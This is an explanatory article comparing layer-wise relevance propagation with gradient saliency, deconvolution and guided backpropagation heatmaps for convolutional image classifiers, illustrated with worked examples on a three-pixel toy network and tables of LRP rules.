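# LRP heatmaps compared with deconvolution and gradient saliency maps for convolutional networks

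## What a pixel heatmap is and the three questions it can answer

A pixel heatmap is an array of numbers, one for each pixel of an image, that scores how important each pixel is to one output of an image classifier. Software usually displays it as a coloured picture beside the original, with stronger colours for higher scores. People use heatmaps to check what a trained network relies on, such as whether a network that labels a photograph "car" uses the car itself, the road under it, or a caption in the corner. Four well-known ways to compute a heatmap are gradient saliency, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All four start from an output of the network and work back through its layers to the pixels, but they can produce very different heatmaps for the same network and image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability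 research, lists such disagreement among the known weaknesses of this family of methods. They disagree partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

### The network and the score it produces

A convolutional neural network turns an image into class scores through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, called its activation. The activations of the bottom layer are the colour values of the pixels. A unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. It multiplies each activation in the patch by a weight, a number learned during training, then sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A set of these weights is called a filter. The network applies the same filter at every position of the image, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map.

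A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Max-pooling layers shrink the feature maps by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. These steps repeat several times, followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The last layer has one unit per class. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical network of this kind on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and had five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and an output layer for 1,000 classes.

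The top units of the network output a raw score for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Heatmap methods usually explain the score before the softmax. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason for using this score when generating artificial images to represent a class. The probability of "car" can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so a procedure that works on the probability need not concentrate on cars. They also used the unnormalised score for their heatmaps. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* does the same for LRP, removing the softmax layer before the backward calculation. Below, $f(x)$ is the class score the network assigns to image $x$.

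One more quantity matters for everything that follows. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ in the next layer through weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution to unit $j$ is the product

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$. A large weight on an inactive unit contributes nothing, and neither does a strong activation on a connection of weight zero.

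The forward pass calculates class scores from pixels. A backward pass starts with a number at the class score, or at some unit lower down, and passes numbers down layer by layer along the same connections until they reach the pixels. The four methods use different rules for passing the numbers down. They also differ in a small final step, because a colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and the heatmap shows only one. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude of the three, while LRP sums the three values with their signs.

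### Four methods and their purposes

The four methods appeared within twenty months of each other and were designed for different purposes. Zeiler and Fergus published deconvolution in November 2013 as a tool for diagnosing networks. After using it to see what the first two layers of an existing network responded to, they shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and applied them at closer spacing, and the altered network classified better. Zeiler and others had already used the reversed network in 2011 for learning without labels. Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford published gradient saliency for convolutional networks in December 2013, acknowledging that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique for Bayesian classification in 2010. A year later, in *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without pooling layers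 and found that deconvolution gave no sharp, recognisable image for its higher layers. To fix this, they combined the deconvolution rule with the gradient rule to create guided backpropagation. Bach, Binder and colleagues, a group based mainly in Berlin, introduced LRP in July 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to let human experts verify individual decisions, and they designed the method for both neural networks and an older type of image classifier.

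For each pixel, gradient saliency takes the partial derivative of the score $f(x)$, which is the rate at which the score rises or falls when the pixel's value changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues described the size of the derivative as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. The map doesn't show why the score is as high as it is. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, note that if each pixel's score is its squared derivative, the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient. They therefore divide up the steepness of $f$ at that image rather than its value.

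Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to find the input pattern that caused a particular activation deep inside the network. They picked one activation, set all others in its layer to zero and projected the result back to the pixels. The resulting image resembles a small piece of the original, with the structures that mattered to that unit standing out. Later comparisons start the same procedure from the class score. Guided backpropagation serves the same purpose and tends to give cleaner pictures. Neither method produces pixel values that represent shares of a total. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, criticized deconvolution for this, because no stated criterion connects the strength of the pattern to the size of the output.

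LRP divides the classifier's score, $f(x)$, among the pixels. A positive share marks evidence for the class and a negative share marks evidence against it, and the method requires the shares to sum to $f(x)$. Bach and colleagues had in mind a classifier in which a score above zero means the object is present and a score below zero means it is absent, so each share measures a contribution relative to complete uncertainty. Zero has no such meaning in a network with 1,000 classes, where training requires only that the correct class score highest. Samek and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch when they applied LRP to such networks.

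*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) sorts the methods in nearly the same way. Gradients describe the function the network computes, deconvolution and guided backpropagation are meant to show the signal in the image that the network responds to, and LRP attributes the output to parts of the input.

### One car, several answers

Zeiler and Fergus tested a network on a photograph of a car with lettering on it. They found the feature map in the fifth layer that responded most strongly to the image and projected it back to the pixels, and the lettering appeared. They then slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Both results can be correct because the lettering excited one feature map, while the class score draws on many, so the wheel can matter more to the final label.

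The difference between the gradient and LRP is smaller and easier to miss. Montavon and colleagues, also using a car as their example, explain that the gradient shows what would make the image more or less a car, while a decomposition of the score shows what makes it a car. A toy calculation shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that a classifier uses only two pixels of the photograph, and that its score for "car" is four times the brightness of the first plus the brightness of the second. The first pixel, in the shadow under the car, has brightness 0, and the second, on the bonnet, has brightness 3.

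| | Shadow pixel | Bonnet pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 3 | |
| Weight, equal to the derivative | 4 | 1 | |
| Contribution to the score | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gradient correctly ranks the shadow pixel first, because brightening it raises the score fastest. The contributions also correctly rank the bonnet pixel first, because the whole score of 3 came from there. Deconvolution would give the same map as the gradient in this case. *Learning how to explain neural networks* points out that for a linear model, one that only weights and adds its inputs, deconvolution and guided backpropagation both reduce to the gradient. This casts doubt on the claim that the two methods display the signal, because a linear model's weights describe how it extracts the signal from the image, not the signal itself.

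*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) illustrates the contrast with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. They argue that the gradient highlights the flowers because changing those pixels could restore the hidden parts of the bird and so raise the score. LRP should instead highlight the red comb and wattle, since the flowers are not evidence for a rooster. This argument stretches the gradient somewhat, because a derivative describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing flowers with parts of a bird is a large change. The two-pixel case does not have this problem.

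Montavon, Samek and Müller, who all helped develop LRP, call the question about contributions the "more basic" one. It probably is for someone who wants to verify a decision, but the gradient is more useful for finding out how easily the image could lose its label.

### Why looking at the pictures does not settle which is better

A heatmap is supposed to mark the pixels that the network's output depends on. These can include pixels outside the object and leave out some inside it, so a heatmap that covers a car more neatly than another is not necessarily better. Judging heatmaps by how neatly they cover the object treats them as segmentation masks, which mark every pixel belonging to an object.

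A network may need only part of an object to recognise it. Simonyan and colleagues expected that their maps might capture only the most discriminative part, so they added a separate step to produce masks. They took pixels above the 95% quantile of the saliency scores as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30% quantile as samples of the background's, then used a colour-segmentation program to label the remaining pixels. Samek and colleagues made the same point with a handwritten "3". A mask of the digit covers all of its strokes, but most of those strokes also occur in an "8". The middle bar together with the gap on the left distinguishes the two, so a useful heatmap has to score the gap even though it contains no ink.

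Important pixels may also lie outside the object. One fifth-layer feature map in Zeiler and Fergus's network responded to the grass in the background of several photographs that otherwise had little in common. If a bicycle's wheels and handlebar are out of sight, a cyclist is still good evidence that a bicycle is there, and a network that uses the cyclist is not making a mistake. Montavon and colleagues describe a study in which Lapuschkin and others estimated how much a classifier relied on context by separately adding up the LRP scores inside and outside the box around the object. The study treated scores outside the box as a finding about the network, although a viewer judging the heatmap by its neatness would have considered them errors in the heatmap.

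When a heatmap of the car photograph highlights the road, either the method has put the scores in the wrong place or the network really does use the road, and a reader cannot tell which by looking. A tidy heatmap on the bodywork is no more reliable, since a poor method could produce one while the network was relying on something else. Heatmaps also depend on the quality of the network. Samek and colleagues note that a classifier that guesses at random will give random heatmaps under any method.

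Human judges also introduce bias. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, called the subjective reading of such pictures a major limitation and noted that the method's developers usually do the inspecting. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, describe this as confirmation bias, because people compare the scores with what they expected to see. A deeper difficulty is that nobody has a record of the network's true reasoning to check a heatmap against. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each of which relies on a measurable substitute for that record.

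- Region perturbation destroys parts of the image in the order in which the heatmap ranks them and records how far the class score falls, which a figure called the AOPC summarises.
- Retraining tests delete the highest-ranked pixels from a whole data set, train a new network on what is left and measure the loss of accuracy.
- Localisation tests measure how well the high scores fall inside a box or outline that annotators have drawn around the object.
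- Tests on constructed data use inputs whose designers decided in advance which parts determine the label.
- Randomisation tests replace trained weights with random ones and check whether the heatmap changes; a related check asks for the heatmap of a different class.
- Stability tests alter the image slightly, or train the same network again, and measure how far the heatmap moves.

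## How gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation send a signal back to the pixels

Gradient saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ only in how they pass a signal back through a ReLU. Each usually starts with 1 at the chosen class score and 0 at the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues compared deconvolution with the gradient for each layer type and showed that the two do the same calculation everywhere except at the ReLUs.

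### Filtering and unpooling

On the backward pass, the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects unit $i$ to unit $j$ carries a signal the other way. Write $r_j$ for the signal that reaches unit $j$ from above and $t_j$ for what remains of it after the ReLU step. The signal that reaches unit $i$ in the layer below is then

$$r_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, t_j .$$

A unit with $t_j = 2$ and a weight of 3 on a pixel sends 6 to that pixel, and the pixel's total is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. Biases do not appear in the formula, because adding a constant to a sum doesn't change how the sum responds to its inputs. They affect the result only by helping determine whether a unit is active.

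Engineers call this step filtering with the transposed filter. In a convolutional layer, it means applying the filter's mirror image. Suppose a filter with weights $(a, b, c)$ slides along a row of pixels, so that each unit takes $a$ times the pixel to its left, $b$ times the pixel directly below it and $c$ times the pixel to its right. Each pixel then feeds the unit to its left through $c$, the unit directly above it through $b$ and the unit to its right through $a$. Signals return through the same weights, so the pixel sums them with the weights in the order $(c, b, a)$. For two-dimensional filters, Zeiler and Fergus describe the operation as flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

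Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, so a backward pass cannot recover the others. Zeiler and Fergus therefore record the position of each maximum during the forward pass, in variables they call switches. Their backward pass places the whole signal at the recorded position and zero everywhere else in the neighbourhood. For example, if four units have activations 0.2, 0, 1.5 and 0.7 and the pooling layer passes back a signal of 3, the units receive 0, 0, 3 and 0. The derivative gives the same result, because a small change to any unit except the largest does not change the maximum.

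### Three rules at the ReLU

Let $z_j$ be the sum that enters the ReLU of unit $j$ on the forward pass. The unit is active if $z_j$ is above zero. With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ standing for 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't, the three rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & t_j = r_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[z_j > 0] \\
\text{deconvolution:}\quad & t_j = r_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_j > 0] \\
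\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & t_j = r_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[z_j > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_j > 0]
\end{aligned}
$$

The gradient rule follows from calculus. An inactive unit still outputs zero when its inputs change slightly, so no signal passes back through it. An active unit behaves like a plain sum, so the signal passes back unchanged, whether it is positive or negative.

Zeiler and Fergus developed the deconvolution rule to reconstruct each layer's activations from those of the layer above. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they argued that a valid reconstruction should not be negative either, and they passed the backward signal through its own ReLU. This backward ReLU does not depend on whether the unit was active on the forward pass.

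Springenberg and colleagues applied both conditions at once. They discarded negative signals because these belong to units that lower the activation they wanted to visualise. They also noted that neither their method nor deconvolution computes a true gradient.

Each unit falls into one of four cases.

| Unit on the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
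|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Positive | $r_j$ | $r_j$ | $r_j$ |
| Active | Negative | $r_j$ | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Positive | 0 | $r_j$ | 0 |
| Inactive | Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) expresses the three rules as one formula, $t_j = h(r_j)\, g'(z_j)$, where $h$ and $g$ can each be either a ReLU or the identity function. For the gradient only $g$ is a ReLU, for deconvolution only $h$ is, and for guided backpropagation both are. If neither were, the formula would give the gradient of the network with its ReLUs removed.

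Deconvolution zeroes the negative entries of the signal from above, and guided backpropagation combines that rule with the gradient's own condition, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) correctly states. Summaries of these methods are sometimes imprecise about the third row of the table. In another survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that both methods add a sign condition to standard backpropagation. This is true only of guided backpropagation, because deconvolution also drops the gradient's condition and so sends signals through units that were silent for the image.

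In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi call this one change "seemingly innocuous" but show that it makes the resulting visualisations look very different. The gradient map highlights the right part of the image but has little structure. Deconvolution reproduces edges and object shapes accurately but spreads them over more of the image. The paper found that combining the two methods gave both structure and localisation.

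### A network with three pixels

A network small enough to work out by hand shows why the three methods differ. It has three grey pixels, $x = (2, 1, 0)$, and three hidden ReLU units, A, B and C, with no biases. The weights from the pixels are $(1, 1, 1)$ for A, $(1, -1, 0)$ for B and $(-1, 1, 2)$ for C. The output is $f = A - B + 2C$.

On the forward pass, A receives $2 + 1 + 0 = 3$ and B receives $2 - 1 = 1$, so both are active. C receives $-2 + 1 + 0 = -1$, so it is inactive and outputs 0. The score is $f = 3 - 1 + 0 = 2$. A backward pass starts with 1 at the output and multiplies it by the output weights, which gives 1 at A, −1 at B and 2 at C.

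| Unit | Activation | Signal from above | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each unit then multiplies what it passes by its weights on the pixels, and the pixels add up the results:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & 1\cdot(1,1,1) - 1\cdot(1,-1,0) = (0,\ 2,\ 1) \\
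\text{deconvolution:}\quad & 1\cdot(1,1,1) + 2\cdot(-1,1,2) = (-1,\ 3,\ 5) \\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & 1\cdot(1,1,1) = (1,\ 1,\ 1)
\end{aligned}
$$

Unit A contributes the same amount to all three maps. Unit B accounts for the whole difference between the gradient and guided backpropagation. It is active and lowers the class score from 3 to 2. In the gradient, B cancels A's contribution at the first pixel and doubles it at the second. Guided backpropagation leaves B out, so its map would be the same if B did not exist, and a viewer could not tell from it that anything in this image counted against the class.

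The whole difference between deconvolution and guided backpropagation comes from unit C, which contributes nothing to the score of 2. Deconvolution still sends C a signal of 2, twice the signal A gets, and C's large weight on the third pixel makes that pixel the most important in the map. The third pixel is black, and it currently affects the score only through A. The gradient at that pixel is correct for small changes. For example, brightening it from 0 to 0.1 raises the score from 2 to 2.1.

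The −1 in the deconvolution map comes from a negative filter weight. The method discards negative signals, but Zeiler and Fergus unpool, then rectify, then filter, so the last filter can still produce negative values at the pixels.

The gradient map sums to 3, the deconvolution map to 7 and the guided backpropagation map to 3, so none of them adds up to the score of 2. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which the next section applies to the same network, is instead designed to divide the score among the pixels.

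The gradient also has weaknesses here. It gives the first pixel 0, yet setting that pixel to black changes the score. With $x = (0, 1, 0)$, A falls to 1, B switches off and C switches on at 1, so $f = 1 - 0 + 2 = 3$. The derivative at the original input does not reflect units that switch on or off further away. Sarpong and Commey state the problem more generally: a feature can change the output substantially and still have a gradient near zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* extends the criticism to deconvolution and guided backpropagation.

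The gradient map can also jump when the image barely changes. Unit C switches on when the third pixel passes 0.5, and the map is $(0, 2, 1)$ just below that value and $(-2, 4, 5)$ just above it. Samek and colleagues trace this jump to the on-off condition $\mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]$. Guided backpropagation keeps that condition, so its map jumps at the same point, from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(-1, 3, 5)$. Deconvolution's ReLU step changes the signal continuously, which Samek and colleagues count in its favour. But in a network with max-pooling, the deconvolution map can jump too, because the signal moves to a new position whenever a different unit becomes the largest in its neighbourhood.

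### Deconvolution without pooling layers

The deconvolution calculation above never used the pixel values. It used the output weights, kept the positive ones and multiplied them by the weights on the pixels. For any network with one hidden layer and no pooling, the score that deconvolution gives pixel $i$ is

$$\sum_j w_{ij} \max(0, v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to the class score. The image $x$ appears nowhere in this expression. Nie and colleagues derive the same result for a convolutional network. Adding more layers doesn't help, since each further step also uses only weights and the signal from above.

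We can check this on the three-pixel network with a very different image, $x = (0, 1, 2)$. Now A is 3, B is inactive, C is 5 and the score is 13 instead of 2. Deconvolution gives $(-1, 3, 5)$ again. The gradient was $(0, 2, 1)$ for the first image but is also $(-1, 3, 5)$ for this one, so the deconvolution map for the first image equals the gradient for the second. All three methods agree on the second image because A and C are active with positive signals, while B is inactive with a negative one.

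In practice, the maps may differ in strength from image to image. If the backward pass starts with the score instead of 1, the maps for the two images are $(-2, 6, 10)$ and $(-13, 39, 65)$. The pattern and ranking of the pixels are still the same.

Samek and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a network without pooling layers trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They computed heatmaps for images of a "3" at slightly different rotations. The LRP heatmaps rotated with the digit, but the deconvolution heatmaps did not. When they computed heatmaps for the class "9" on the same images, deconvolution also could not identify the parts of the image that counted against a "9", because it had discarded the negative signals at the ReLUs.

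The main objection to this demonstration is that it takes deconvolution outside its intended use. Zeiler and Fergus designed the method for networks with max-pooling, and Samek and colleagues say themselves that with pooling layers the maps would adapt to the image. The people who ran the demonstration also helped develop LRP, and they reported only a few pictures without measurements, but neither fact matters much here because the formula already implies the result.

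In the 2017 journal version, Samek and colleagues widened the claim to say that "both the methods" give only average features on a network without pooling. If they meant to include gradient saliency, the claim is too broad. A gradient map depends on which ReLUs are active, which depends on the image, as the two maps $(0, 2, 1)$ and $(-1, 3, 5)$ show. For gradient saliency, the claim would hold only for a purely linear network or for images that activate the same units.

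Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation while working with a network that had no pooling layers and so no switches to record. They first saw this as a chance to use a backward pass that takes nothing from an image, which should show what a unit has learned in general. This produced one clear pattern per filter in the first three layers but failed at higher layers. They explained that units in lower layers respond to a narrow range of patterns, so a single picture can represent what activates them, while units in higher layers respond to an object in many positions and forms, which no single picture can represent. At higher layers, the backward pass therefore needs information from a particular image, and guided backpropagation gets it from the record of which ReLUs were active.

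To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the trained network's subsampling steps with 2 by 2 max-pooling, which provided switches (the recorded positions of the maxima). Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Adding the pooling after training might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network that had max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. They judged all of these results by eye. *Inverting Visual Representations* (2016) also describes the switches as crucial to deconvolution, but it cites Springenberg and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence.

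Nie and colleagues explain why pooling positions make such a difference. Activations after a ReLU are zero or positive, so the largest one in a neighbourhood almost always belongs to an active unit. The backward pass places the signal at the recorded maximum, and so on an active unit rather than an inactive one. If unit C in the example shared a pooling neighbourhood with any active unit, its activation of 0 would not be the maximum, so it would receive no signal and contribute nothing to the deconvolution map. The switches thus have roughly the same effect as the condition $\mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]$, and deconvolution approximates guided backpropagation.

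The approximation sends the signal to exactly one unit in each neighbourhood, even when none of the units are active or several are. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors might cause the texture-like patterns that often cover deconvolution maps.

One experiment tested the role of pooling on a small convolutional network with 256 filters and random, untrained weights, using a photograph of a tabby cat. Without pooling, deconvolution produced noise. When one max-pooling layer was added and nothing else changed, the cat became recognisable in the deconvolution map, while the gradient and guided backpropagation maps did not change. The experiment isolates pooling as the source of the image information in deconvolution. It also shows that an untrained network can produce a picture of a cat, which is a separate problem discussed in the section on trained weights.

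### From three colour values to one score

The pixels in the example were grey, so each received one number. A colour pixel receives three, and different ways of combining them can rank pixels differently. Suppose the backward pass gives pixel P the values 3, −4 and 0 for red, green and blue, and pixel Q the values 3, 3 and 3.

| Way of combining | Pixel P | Pixel Q | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
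| Largest magnitude | 4 | 3 | P |
| 2-norm (root of the sum of squares) | 5 | 5.2 | Q |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 9 | Q |
| Sum with signs | −1 | 9 | Q |

For a gradient, each of these scores measures a different rate of change in the class score. The largest magnitude is the fastest change that altering a single colour can produce. The 2-norm is the fastest change that a small step of fixed length can produce when the step may go in any direction, for instance less green and more red. The sum of absolute values is the rate when all three colours change by the same amount, each in whichever direction raises the class score. The sum with signs is the rate when all three colours rise by the same amount, so that the pixel gets brighter. Brightening P slightly lowers the class score, even though changing its green alone has a strong effect. These interpretations do not apply to deconvolution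 or guided backpropagation, because their values are not derivatives of the class score.

Simonyan and colleagues used the largest magnitude among each pixel's colour-channel derivatives, or the absolute value of the single derivative for grey images. They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. Samek and colleagues computed both the 2-norm and the largest magnitude across the channels, for the gradient and for deconvolution.

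Both of those options discard the sign. For the gradient, the sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score, and after the norm a derivative of −5 looks the same as one of 5. The sign does not show whether the pixel's current value is evidence for or against the class. If a black pixel has a negative derivative, for example, brightening it would lower the score, so its present darkness suits the class even though the derivative is negative.

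Keeping the sign at the pixels would recover even less for deconvolution and guided backpropagation, because both methods have already removed the negative signals at every ReLU above. Any remaining minus signs come from the weights of the lowest filters, like the −1 in $(-1, 3, 5)$, and unit B's effect is missing from that map however one combines the colours.

The sign also matters when researchers average maps. SmoothGrad, a refinement of gradient saliency, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the resulting gradients, which removes much of the speckle. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network's function. This no longer holds if researchers take absolute values before averaging. If a pixel's derivative is 1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is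 0 and the unsigned average is 1. The unsigned map therefore marks the pixel as important even though the smoothed function does not respond to it.

These choices can affect a comparison between methods. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) presents a benchmark that compares heatmaps with masks of the relevant objects, which requires one non-negative number per pixel. The paper tests ten ways of reducing the colour values to that number, four of which set negative values to zero first, and reports the best result for each method and each measure. This keeps a poor choice of reduction from putting a method at a disadvantage, but the scores then show each method at its best, and two scores for the same method may come from heatmaps computed differently.

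## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the pixels

LRP starts its backward pass with the class score rather than 1. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, and the heatmap shows the relevance that reaches each pixel.

### Conservation

Write $R_j$ for the relevance of unit $j$ and $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ for the part of it that goes down to unit $i$. Bach and colleagues call these parts messages and require two things of them:

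$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

Each unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives, and the unit passes on exactly that amount. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to $f(x)$. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out.

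Bach and colleagues present conservation as a set of constraints that many different algorithms could satisfy, and they give an example of a bad one, which divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the three-pixel network, unit B receives a contribution of 2 from the first pixel and −1 from the second. If B had a relevance of 1, this rule would give the pixels 2/3 and 1/3. These shares add up to B's relevance, but they make the second pixel seem to have helped activate B when it actually reduced B's activation.

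A better rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions with their signs:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

This basic rule, LRP-0, divides B's relevance of 1 into 2 and −1. An input that lowers a unit's activation gets relevance of the opposite sign to the unit's. If the unit counts against the class, its relevance is negative, so an input that lowers its activation gets positive relevance. LRP can therefore give a pixel positive relevance through a negative weight, because reducing the evidence against a class counts as evidence for it.

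LRP needs no special rule at a ReLU. An inactive unit has an activation of 0, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance from it. At a max-pooling layer, Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the largest activation. Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing it in proportion to the activations, so that the map changes gradually when a different unit becomes the largest. Under the proportional rule, four units with activations 0.2, 0, 1.5 and 0.7 that share a relevance of 3 receive 0.25, 0, 1.875 and 0.875.

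### Rules for contributions that cancel

LRP-0 produces noisy heatmaps when a unit's contributions nearly cancel. If a unit has two inputs that contribute 10 and −9, their sum is 1, so LRP-0 divides a relevance of 1 into 10 for one input and −9 for the other. These large values of opposite sign then spread through the layers below. The other common rules deal with this in different ways.

| Rule | Input contributing 10 | Input contributing −9 | Sum |
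|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 1 | 5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 1.82 | −0.82 | 1 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LRP-ε adds a small number to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j .$$

With ε = 1, a unit whose contributions sum to 100 passes on 99% of its relevance, while a unit whose contributions sum to 1 passes on half. The rule therefore reduces the relevance passed on by barely active units, including those whose inputs nearly cancel, and has little effect on strongly active ones. The relevance that isn't passed on is lost, so the pixel relevances no longer sum to the score. Samek and colleagues describe this as relaxing conservation in return for numerical stability.

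LRP-αβ divides the positive and negative contributions separately. With $z^+$ for the positive part of a contribution and $z^-$ for the negative part,

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \ \beta \ge 0 .$$

No share can exceed α in size, even when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. But the user, not the network, sets the amount of negative relevance. Under LRP-α2β1, a unit with a relevance of 1 sends 2 to its positive contributors and −1 to its negative ones, whether the negative contributions were almost as strong as the positive ones or a thousand times weaker. Montavon and colleagues accordingly describe the setting as a way to inject negative relevance "in a controlled manner".

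Papers write this rule with two sign conventions. Samek and colleagues (2015) put a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so their standard setting is α = 2 and β = −1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) puts a minus sign before β and requires α − β = 1, so the same setting becomes α = 2 and β = 1. The two settings produce identical heatmaps, but entering β = −1 from a paper that uses the first convention into software that uses the second would break the condition α − β = 1 and apply a different rule.

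LRP-α1β0, also called the $z^+$ rule, ignores negative contributions. Excitation backprop, a method developed separately, uses the same rule. Deep Taylor decomposition gives it some theoretical support. This derivation treats a unit's relevance as a function of the unit's inputs and lowers only the inputs that excite the unit until the relevance reaches zero. A first-order expansion around that point divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to how much lowering each one reduced it. The inhibiting inputs are unchanged, so they receive nothing, and the result is exactly LRP-α1β0. The derivation requires biases of zero or below, and below the top layer it also treats some varying quantities as constant. It explains where the rule comes from, but lowering only the exciting inputs already leaves out the evidence against the class.

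LRP-γ lies between LRP-0 and LRP-α1β0. It boosts each positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j .$$

The LRP-γ rule is identical to LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches LRP-α1β0 as γ grows. The extra weight it gives to positive contributions keeps the denominator of an active unit well away from zero. Inputs with negative contributions still receive some relevance, and their share depends on how strong those contributions were.

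### The rules on the three-pixel network

The network's input pixels are $(2, 1, 0)$. Units A = 3 and B = 1 are active, unit C is inactive, and the output is $f = A - B + 2C = 2$. A contributes 3 to the output, B contributes −1 and C contributes 0.

Under LRP-ε with ε near 0, these contributions are also the units' relevances. LRP divides A's relevance of 3 among the pixels in proportion to their contributions to A, which are 2, 1 and 0. This gives $(2, 1, 0)$. It divides B's relevance of −1 in proportion to 2, −1 and 0, which gives $(-2, 1, 0)$. The pixels' total relevances are the sum, $(0, 2, 0)$.

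| Rule | Unit A | Unit B | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, ε near 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0 | 7/6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 12/5 | −2/5 | 16/15 | 14/15 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 4 | −2 | 4/3 | 14/3 | 0 | 6 |

The first pixel gets a 0 under LRP-ε, even though the network uses it, because its effects cancel. It contributes equally to A, which raises the class score, and to B, which lowers it. On the heatmap, it looks the same as a pixel with no connections.

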